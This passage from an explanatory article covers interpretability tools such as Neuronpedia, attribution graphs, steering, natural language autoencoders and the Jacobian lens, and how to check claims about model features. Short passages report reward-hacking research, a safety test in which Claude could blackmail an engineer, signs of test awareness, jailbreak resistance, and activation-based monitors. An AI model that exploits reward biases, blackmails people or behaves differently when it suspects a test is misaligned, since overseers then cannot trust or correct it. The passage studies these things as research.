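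A team whose model or method Neuronpedia doesn't support can compute its graphs elsewhere and upload them, as Goodfire did for GPT-2. The site provides a checker that finds errors and missing fields in the file. Readers of an uploaded graph can regroup its nodes and share the result. To let others trace new prompts with circuit-tracer, the team also has to publish its transcoders, with top examples for each feature.

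Hanna and colleagues repeated the California test on Gemma 2 2B. The unmodified model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and "Sacramento" wasn't among its top five tokens. After they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10, "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. They word the prompt differently in their text and their chart, so it's worth trying both versions when repeating the test.

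Multiplying by −4 and 10 is a strong intervention, though such values are common. Ameisen and colleagues often needed multipliers well below zero to change an output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Both choices make a test more likely to succeed, so a publisher should show results for several strengths and layer ranges.

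Since August 2025, readers have been able to run such tests on Neuronpedia without code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrated this with the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature, which wasn't in the graph, changed the answer to "Sacramento". Readers can also run a control, such as suppressing an equally influential group that shouldn't affect the choice of state.

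### Findings that others reproduced

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They reported that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Most of this work used small models, whose behaviour and mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's.

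The two-step answer about Dallas is the clearest success, and Gemma 2 2B also has the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The finding that a model can represent an idea separately from the language it answers in also held up. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma 2 2B normally continues with "baloncesto", the Spanish word for basketball. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the features for Spanish, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

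Outside researchers also used the method to discover features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the end of a clause and help the model interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of a new clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a stricter test on a task researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, made a graph for this one prompt, and then measured what the most influential features do for about 100 starting years.

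The graph led to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but these features looked different from the known neurons. Some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Others worked like entries in a table, and one had an effect only when the starting year was 11. The sixth most influential of 146 features for the answer "20" promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has nothing to do with the task. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

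Readers can't tell from a single graph whether the model used a general rule or a special case, because both explain the one answer equally well. Whoever publishes the graph can check by measuring the same features on related prompts, as Goodfire did. Looking at top examples wasn't enough in Goodfire's case, because one feature had an effect only for the year 11 but its top examples showed it active after many other numbers. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner result.

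Graphs also failed to recover a mechanism for addition that other researchers had evidence for, in which language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. In graphs of the same task, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues instead found features that act as lookup tables, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They suspect that transcoders break up geometric structures like the helix, because training rewards transcoders for accurate predictions and not for preserving the geometry. A reader therefore can't tell from a graph whether the lookup tables come from the model or the transcoder.

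### How often graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to measure precisely. Newcomers should probably expect a lower rate, since Lindsey and colleagues are experts using their own tools. If every graph takes one or two hours to read, finding a useful one takes about four to eight hours, though readers may give up on a bad graph sooner. The published examples are all successes, so a team that publishes a few clear graphs should also report how many prompts it tried.

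If error nodes dominate a graph, readers can't trace an output back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand such a prompt, but transcoders do worse on such unusual text than on ordinary text. The joint post also reports that graphs of open models often have too many error nodes.

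An attribution graph doesn't show why attention heads attended to a particular token. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", a model can use induction heads to complete it with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Pruning less wouldn't fix either graph, because the missing step wasn't there before pruning.

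An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the model's answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include these features, though they aren't active on that prompt. The researchers found them by comparing it with a prompt about an invented "Michael Batkin". Publishing graphs for both prompts is a practical way to show the features that the Jordan graph omits.

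**Disagreement between transcoders.** Two transcoders can give quite different graphs for the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues published matching pairs for their 18-layer model:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, on an analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score, on a sentence from a patent text | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness, on the same sentence | 0.80 | 0.78 |

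The cross-layer graph in each pair is easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer graph combines into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other step by step, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

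The size of the transcoder also affects which features appear in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. A node named "say 'during'" in one graph may therefore be missing from the next, even if the model does the same thing both times.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared more designs on GPT-2 and found that cross-layer transcoders usually had better replacement scores, though per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. A per-layer set is therefore a sensible start for a team with little computing power. They also found that a transcoder can improve on one measure and get worse on another. For example, extra training brought one rewritten model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.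 They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

Publishers can deal with some of this disagreement by releasing graphs from two transcoders for each prompt. Steps that appear in both graphs are less likely to be artefacts of one transcoder. The two graphs can still contain the same mistakes, because both leave out how attention works.

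### Attention and weight-sparse models in 2026

Neuronpedia's April 2026 additions address two of these weaknesses. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs that include attention. The graphs use a method from the research group OpenMOSS that replaces both the attention layers and the MLP blocks with interpretable parts. Readers can make such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B.

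The new nodes are triangles, to distinguish them from the round transcoder features. Selecting one shows where it attends in its top examples. It also lists the features that contributed most to which token it attends to, both singly and in pairs with one feature at each of the two tokens. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the missing step should appear in this list as a pair of features that link the second "Aunt" to the word after the first. The pairs need to be ranked because two tokens with 100 active features each have 10,000 possible pairs.

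The other addition avoids transcoders. OpenAI trained a model on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. Readers can trace the model's own connections, and there are no error nodes because no part of the model has been replaced. Neuronpedia's viewer shows one MLP neuron at a time, along with the residual stream channels it reads from and writes to, and the other neurons that use those channels. The viewer covers only the MLP blocks, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work is "not yet fully validated". Readers also can't use such a model to explain how an existing model like Gemma works, because the sparse model had to be trained this way from the start.

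Neuronpedia had to adapt its pages for this model. Negative activations have their own meaning, so each page shows the strongest positive and negative examples, with separate labels. One neuron is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted". The usual labelling prompts produced useless labels such as "snippets of code", while a new prompt for Python produced more specific ones such as "for loop and its iterable". Ordinary Python files contain comments and names absent from the model's training data, which made the top examples unreadable until Neuronpedia simplified the files.

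Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim built Weightpedia, another site for the same model, with pages for individual weights. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code, and show samples where the effect is strong and where it is weak. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when that weight matters. Readers could test such a program on code that its authors had not seen.

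## Letting readers run the model

With a live tool, readers can test a feature's label on their own text. For example, the GPT-2 Small feature labelled "mentions of blog posts" seemed to be active too often for that label. A reader can enter "I read it on her blog" and then replace "blog" with "diary", "newsletter" or "website". If the feature is as active on "newsletter" as on "blog", the label is too narrow. It's best to change one word at a time so the reader can tell which change made the difference.

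Some live tools also let readers change a feature and see the model's resulting output. These demonstrations are persuasive, and readers can easily overestimate what they prove.

### From the browser to the model and back

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a tool of this kind in September 2024. It was a chat page connected to a server that ran Llama 3 8B together with an SAE. A request to such a tool goes through roughly these steps:

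1. The browser sends the reader's text, along with any features to change and their new values.
2. A web server checks the length of the text and how many requests the reader has made recently. It then passes the request to a machine with a GPU, or puts it in a queue.
3. The GPU machine splits the text into tokens and runs the model up to the layer that the SAE was trained on.
4. The SAE's encoder converts the activations at that layer into features. If the reader wants to change one, the program changes it and puts the new activations back into the model.
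5. The remaining layers run, and the model produces its next token. To write a whole answer, the machine repeats steps 3 to 5 for every token.
6. The server sends the answer and the feature activations back, and the browser displays them.

A page that only shows activations can stop after step 4, so it needs far less computation than one that writes answers.

A publisher may also have to keep a public tool from producing harmful text. Goodfire filtered user input and model output, and it removed features it considered harmful. According to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B, counting dead features. Removing features is reasonable for a public service, but readers can then no longer draw a fair random sample. A publisher can reduce the problem by keeping each removed feature's number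 in the list, with the reason for its removal.

### Steering a feature

Steering sets a feature to a value that the reader chooses. Goodfire changes one feature's activation and leaves the rest of the model's activations alone. In the notation used earlier, setting feature i to the value v turns the activations x into

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

In the toy example, the base64 text has the activations (3.5, 4.2), and the base64 feature, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), has an activation of 5. Raising the feature's activation to 10 changes the text's activations to (3.5, 4.2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.5, 8.2). Setting it to zero ablates the feature. A reader can also set it to 10 on the Arabic text, where it is normally zero, to add a concept the text doesn't contain.

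Goodfire let users set the feature to any value between its highest recorded activation and the negative of that number. An encoder never produces negative activations, so the lower half of this range puts the model in a state that doesn't occur naturally.

Readers also have to find a feature worth steering. Goodfire's tool suggested some by calculating how a small change in each feature would affect the logit of a token the model had written, minus the average of all logits. Subtracting the average leaves out features that merely raise the logit of every token. The tool then added up these effects over every position in the text and listed the features with the largest totals.

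The result depends heavily on how much a feature is strengthened. In Goodfire's demonstration with Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude then rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate.

| Strength | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech, before any large rise in Claude's rating |
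| About 0.5 | Full pirate style, and a sharp rise in the rating |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, except the size of the galaxy |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with nautical units such as knots and far smaller numbers |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, but still a high rating |

Claude's instructions didn't mention factual accuracy, so its rating couldn't reflect it. Goodfire expects a separate fact check would solve this, but warns that machine ratings may miss other problems. A publisher should therefore show the steered answers next to the unsteered one, because a reader who saw only the ratings would have no reason to prefer 0.6 to 1.4.

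### What steering shows about a feature

The pirate example shows that adding enough of the feature's direction can make Llama talk like a pirate, but not that Llama uses the feature when a user asks for pirate speech. To test that, a reader could ask for pirate speech, check that the feature is active, and ablate it. If the pirate speech continues, the model can produce it without the feature. A tool should also mark the feature's usual range on the slider. If a feature never exceeds 10 in ordinary text, an effect that appears only at 40 is weak evidence about its normal role.

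A failed steering attempt is just as hard to interpret. Goodfire found that some features steer reliably while other, very similar-looking ones have little or no effect. It suspects that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, so changing one layer affects only part of the concept. Suppressing a behaviour often required lowering several near-duplicate features at once, so a reader who lowers one feature and sees no change can't conclude that its label is wrong.

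In Goodfire's experience, SAEs that are smaller and sparser than usual work better for steering, while larger ones are probably better for detecting concepts in text. A team that wants to offer both may need two SAEs.

### The Assistant Axis

Three live tools that Neuronpedia released with Anthropic papers in 2026 don't depend on an SAE. The Assistant Axis, from January, uses a single direction in Llama 70B's activations to measure how closely the model keeps to its assistant persona. The demo plots this measure over a conversation and also offers a version of the model with "activation capping", which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. A cap has no effect until the model drifts past the limit, whereas steering with a fixed strength changes every answer.

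Readers can compare the default and capped models on prepared conversations or on ones they write themselves. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the capped model gives less harmful and less sycophantic answers and resists jailbreaks better. They say it can still be broken and invite readers to try. They also warn that one of the prepared conversations refers to self-harm.

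Showing the capped and uncapped models side by side lets readers compare their answers, and more steering tools should do this. One pair of answers is still weak evidence, because a model that picks its words partly at random can give two quite different answers without any intervention. Readers should run the same conversation several times before attributing a difference to the cap.

### Natural language autoencoders

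A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

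FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, and h̄ the average activation over many texts. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbalizer for straying from that style.

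On Neuronpedia, readers can enter a message, select a token and read a description of its activation. They can also edit the model's reply, for instance by changing "cat" to "dog", and see how the description changes. In May, the site supported one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A volunteer, Andy Xu, later trained an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia found this NLA surprisingly usable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce harder cases with it, such as a planned rhyme.

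An NLA reads only one layer, so its descriptions can leave out information found at other layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the program that scored its answers in training. Descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through often named the individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

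### Invented explanations

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) warns above all that NLA descriptions can contain false claims. In one example, an NLA described a couplet about a rabbit as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in it. General claims are more reliable than specific ones. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Readers can check for recurring claims by opening the descriptions of the last ten tokens instead of just one.

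These percentages cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. In a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing like that. Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and stayed level or became rarer when the prompts were more realistic.

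Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, but point out that activations that represent only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would give the same results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

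Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out false descriptions, because a description may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

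The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. The researchers had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, even though 99.3% of its claims were false. The false summaries usually still quoted the last token correctly, which may have been enough to reach that score. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

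In the normally trained NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage of training. That is much worse than for Opus 4.6, and this NLA had a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that unsupported details increase with standard training, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Chen proposes a variant called Flow-NLA, which models the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting one. On three families of models, it limited the growth in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful. Since the rate varies so much, a publisher should measure it for the NLA on the site instead of citing another paper's figure.

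Programmers can also test a description by editing it and steering with the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a couplet whose second line Claude would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the description so that it mentioned a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two activations. They then added it to the model's own activation h:

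h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the size of the change relative to h. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

A second experiment is more informative, because adding a mouse direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had less effect. The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the activation could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that steering would then have the same effect. The experiment does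 show that the activation influences the choice, but steering can usually show no more than that.

### NLAs as feature labellers

Neuronpedia also tried giving the verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature in place of an activation. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that this sometimes produced a reasonable label that matched the feature's top examples. The method could be cheaper than labeling features with a frontier model, and its labels don't depend on which examples the publisher puts in a prompt. But they call the trial "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. The verbalizer is trained on whole activations, and a feature is only one of the terms that add up to an activation, so many labels may well be poor.

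They also tried three ways of scoring existing labels with an NLA:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Convert the label into an activation and compare it with the feature's direction | Almost always a very bad score |
| Compare the label with the verbalizer's description of the feature | Works acceptably |
| Compare it with the last paragraph of that description only | Works slightly better |

The last method works only if the NLA puts information about the token in its final paragraph, which these NLAs do but others may not. The second and third methods measure only whether two machine-written texts agree. Until someone runs a proper comparison, it would be sensible to show NLA labels next to the usual ones, as a supplement.

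### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations favour at each layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. To make a J-lens, researchers compute these tables at many token positions and average them for each layer, which gives a fixed conversion from that layer's activations to word scores. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens includes the average effect of the later layers.

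In Neuronpedia's example, a reader asks Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is at the top of the tool's list before it answers. Gurnee and colleagues argue in the J-lens paper that models hold such intermediate concepts in a shared workspace. The list doesn't prove that the model used "spiders", so the tool also lets readers swap one concept for another in the layers they choose. If swapping in "ants" changed the answer to six, that would be good evidence that the model uses the concept. Neuronpedia found it easy to steer small models too hard, and got the intended result only by changing fewer layers. It provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

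Some words in the lens's list may be spurious, though the lens can't produce a fabricated narrative as an NLA can. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Readers can try it on Neuronpedia with Qwen3.6 27B, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

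Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for turning activations into text have become more important to Anthropic because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey adds that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team still doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Public readers have even more reason for caution, since they rarely have the training data and other evidence that Anthropic used to confirm its findings.

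### Rate limits, speed and correct numbers

An NLA writes hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation, so it is expensive to offer for free. In May 2026, Neuronpedia limited each user of its NLA API to 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. That allows 1,920 tokens an hour, so a 20,000-token transcript would take more than ten hours. The limit is more than enough for testing a few sentences, and researchers who need more can ask for a higher limit.

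In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) announced interp-engine on 31 August. This open-source program runs Neuronpedia's live tools, and Lin wrote that its speed lets the site raise such limits and host larger models. Interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve language models. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, while interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 kinds of points, which have the same names in every model.

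Lin reports that interp-engine runs the large model DeepSeek V4 Flash with more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, the usual research library. In a demonstration of the J-lens on the same model, it finished about seven times faster. Throughput is the total work a server completes in a given time, so the 40-fold gain matters more to whoever pays for the GPUs. A single reader waiting for an answer will probably see a speedup closer to sevenfold. Interp-engine also includes a calculator that suggests a suitable GPU.

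Wrong activations are harder to notice than slow computation. If a program reads a layer's activations before normalization when the SAE was built for those after it, the page will still show plausible-looking features. Neuronpedia compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability software. This exposed several errors in the other programs, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. The scripts are public, so a team can repeat the checks before it releases a live tool. Even without them, running a few prompts through two libraries and comparing the activations is an easy precaution.

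### Remote access for programmers

A live tool allows only the experiments its designers built in. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers write their own in Python with its library, nnsight. The library sends each experiment to NDIF's servers, which run it inside an open-weight model on shared GPUs and return the values the researcher chose to save. For example, a researcher could change an activation at one token in one layer, repeat this for 1,000 prompts, and record the probability of every answer.

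NDIF lets researchers work with models too large for their own GPUs, but they have to program and can use only the models it hosts. It also has no feature pages or sliders to help newcomers find something worth testing. The two approaches share some software, since Chanin and colleagues wrote in January that Neuronpedia was using nnsight to run several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. A team can serve both audiences by releasing a live tool for quick tests and a short nnsight script that reproduces its main result. The script will also run on a researcher's own GPU.

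## Checking and extending a published claim

Researchers usually name a feature after a few striking examples, so a reader who wants to check the name has to look at what those examples leave out. These steps work for most claims about a single feature or neuron:

1. State the claim precisely enough that some result would contradict it.
2. Open the exact unit, using its model, dictionary and number.
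3. Look below the top examples, at texts from the whole activation range.
4. Search for rival features that are active on the same texts or cover cases the unit misses.
5. Try counterexamples, including texts that fit the claim in an unusual way and texts that only nearly fit it.
6. Test the causal effect by ablating or steering the unit.
7. Draw random features from the same dictionary and judge them by the same standard, to see how typical the case is.

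Only steps 5 and 6 require a running model, so it makes sense to do the others first. In a recorded tool, readers can do those two steps only with the texts and ablations the publisher saved.

### The Arabic-script feature

Feature A/1/3450 from Bricken and colleagues is good for practice because a program can check whether a character is in Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, gives Arabic script its own blocks of numbers.

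The claim needs care even so. An "Arabic feature" could detect the language, the script, or any text that runs from right to left. These readings make different predictions:

| Text | Detects the language | Detects the script | Detects right-to-left text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Active | Active | Active |
| Persian | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
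| Hebrew | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Bricken and colleagues found that feature A/1/3450 is also active on Persian and Urdu, so it doesn't detect the Arabic language specifically. Hebrew has its own feature, A/1/416, so A/1/3450 is probably not a general detector of right-to-left text. The claim to test is therefore that A/1/3450 is active on Arabic script and little else.

The top examples support this, and the weaker ones are more mixed:

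| Activation of A/1/3450 | Share of tokens in Arabic script | Compared with the share in all text (0.13%) |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 25% | About 190 times as high |
| Any activation | 81% | About 620 times as high |
| Above 5 | 98% | About 750 times as high |

A share of 25% is high given how rare Arabic is in the data. Even at the weakest activations, a token is much more likely than average to be Arabic, though activations this weak would make a bad detector.

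These figures don't reveal how much Arabic the feature misses. Bricken and colleagues give a correlation of 0.74, over 40 million tokens, between the feature's activation and a score for how likely each token is to be Arabic. A correlation combines false alarms and misses in one number. A reader who knows the feature's density can separate them:

share of Arabic tokens on which the feature is active = 81% × density / 0.13%

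A density of 0.12%, for example, would mean that the feature is active on 75% of Arabic tokens.

Some of the misses follow a pattern. In the random examples, A/1/3450 was inactive on five cases of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 is usually active only on the second, while A/1/3399 is active on the first. Detecting Arabic in this model would therefore require at least these three features.

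When a feature and a test disagree, the test may be wrong. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA feature with a program that accepts only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. They checked a sample of disagreements by hand, and the feature was right in all but two. For instance, the program had rejected real sequences because they contained a space. The base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.38 with its test, mostly because the test also accepted hexadecimal strings. A few dozen disagreements are worth reading before concluding that the feature is wrong.

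For the causal step, the page for A/1/3450 has a histogram of logit weights in which Arabic characters and pieces of them form a small, separate group at the high end. Logit weights could exaggerate the feature's role, for example if the feature were active only where other features had already made those tokens very unlikely. The saved ablations are evidence against this, because the harm to the model's predictions of Arabic grows with the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model's continuation was consistent with the feature representing Arabic script.

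None of this shows whether other features are as clear. Readers can check a random sample, but they should decide what counts as clear before opening any of its pages. If 14 out of 20 random features are clear, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clear features in the whole dictionary is about 48% to 85%. If 70 out of 100 are clear, it is about 60% to 78%. Anthropic also published pages for the model's neurons and for features from the version of the model with shuffled weights. A colleague can mix some of these into the sample so that the reader scores every page without knowing where it came from.

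The public pages cover some of these facts completely and others only in part:

| Fact about A/1/3450 | What the public pages show | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Strong examples are Arabic and weak ones are mixed | Examples from each activation range | Nothing |
| The shares of 0.13%, 25%, 81% and 98% | Enough examples for a rough guess | Activations on millions of tokens, and a rule for which tokens are Arabic |
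| A/1/3134 covers "al-" | All active features on a saved Arabic passage | Activations on more Arabic text, to see how often this happens |
| The feature makes Arabic tokens more likely | Logit weights and saved ablations | The model, to try other texts |
| Holding the feature high makes the model write matching text | Nothing beyond the paper's own samples | The model |
| A second model has almost the same feature (correlation 0.91) | A page for that feature, B/1/1334 | Activations from both models, to compute the correlation |

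Readers who want to count for themselves can use an open-weight model. Neuronpedia has a page for feature 11443 in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with the machine-written label "various forms of the Arabic script". The page's examples come from about 3.1 million tokens of text. If Arabic were as rare there as in Anthropic's data, the text would contain about 4,100 Arabic tokens, which is enough to estimate the shares but probably too few to find rare exceptions. The model and its SAE are public, so readers can run them on text with more Arabic.

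### Words that a feature misses

The "al-" gap was easy to notice because another Arabic feature filled it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found gaps that are much harder to see. They tested whether features in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B, track the first letter of a word. Spelling is convenient to study because the right answer is known for every word.

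The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe for each letter. In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead.

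Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as feature 6510's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature would have. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect. This second test makes the case convincing, because ablating a feature for "short" could have damaged the spelling in some other way.

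The cause is the penalty on feature activations in SAE training. Suppose that "starts with S" has direction p and "short" has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. On the word "short", the activations are p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction gives each feature an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. If the "short" feature instead has the combined direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct the same activations alone with an activation of √2. The S feature then stays at zero, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training favours this solution whenever one concept always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues saw this effect in a toy SAE with four known features, and it disappeared when the features occurred independently.

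To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which the main features for the letter were all inactive. They ablated the other features on each word and recorded an absorption if one feature mattered far more than the rest and its direction partly matched the probe's. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out words where several features absorb the letter together or the main feature is weakly active. The method also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

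The label "starts with S" for feature 6510 held for most words but failed on some that were hard to predict, including "short". Neuronpedia supplied top examples for the study, but the feature's page could not have revealed this gap because it lists only texts on which the feature is active. The researchers needed the downloadable SAEs to find it. Such gaps matter most for a feature meant to warn of a problem such as deception.

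With a live tool, a reader can run a small version of this test by typing in 50 common words that fit the label and noting where the feature is inactive. For each miss, the reader can then list the features that are active on that word. Sometimes a miss only means the concept is split between two features. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one feature covers words that start with a lowercase "l" and another covers words that start with a capital "L". Such a split does little harm, because a reader who finds both features can use them together. The "al-" gap in Anthropic's model could be of either kind. To check, a researcher would need to measure whether the direction of A/1/3134 includes a general Arabic component, and whether ablating that component changes the model's predictions.

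### Readers' tests of Claude's features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described features of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

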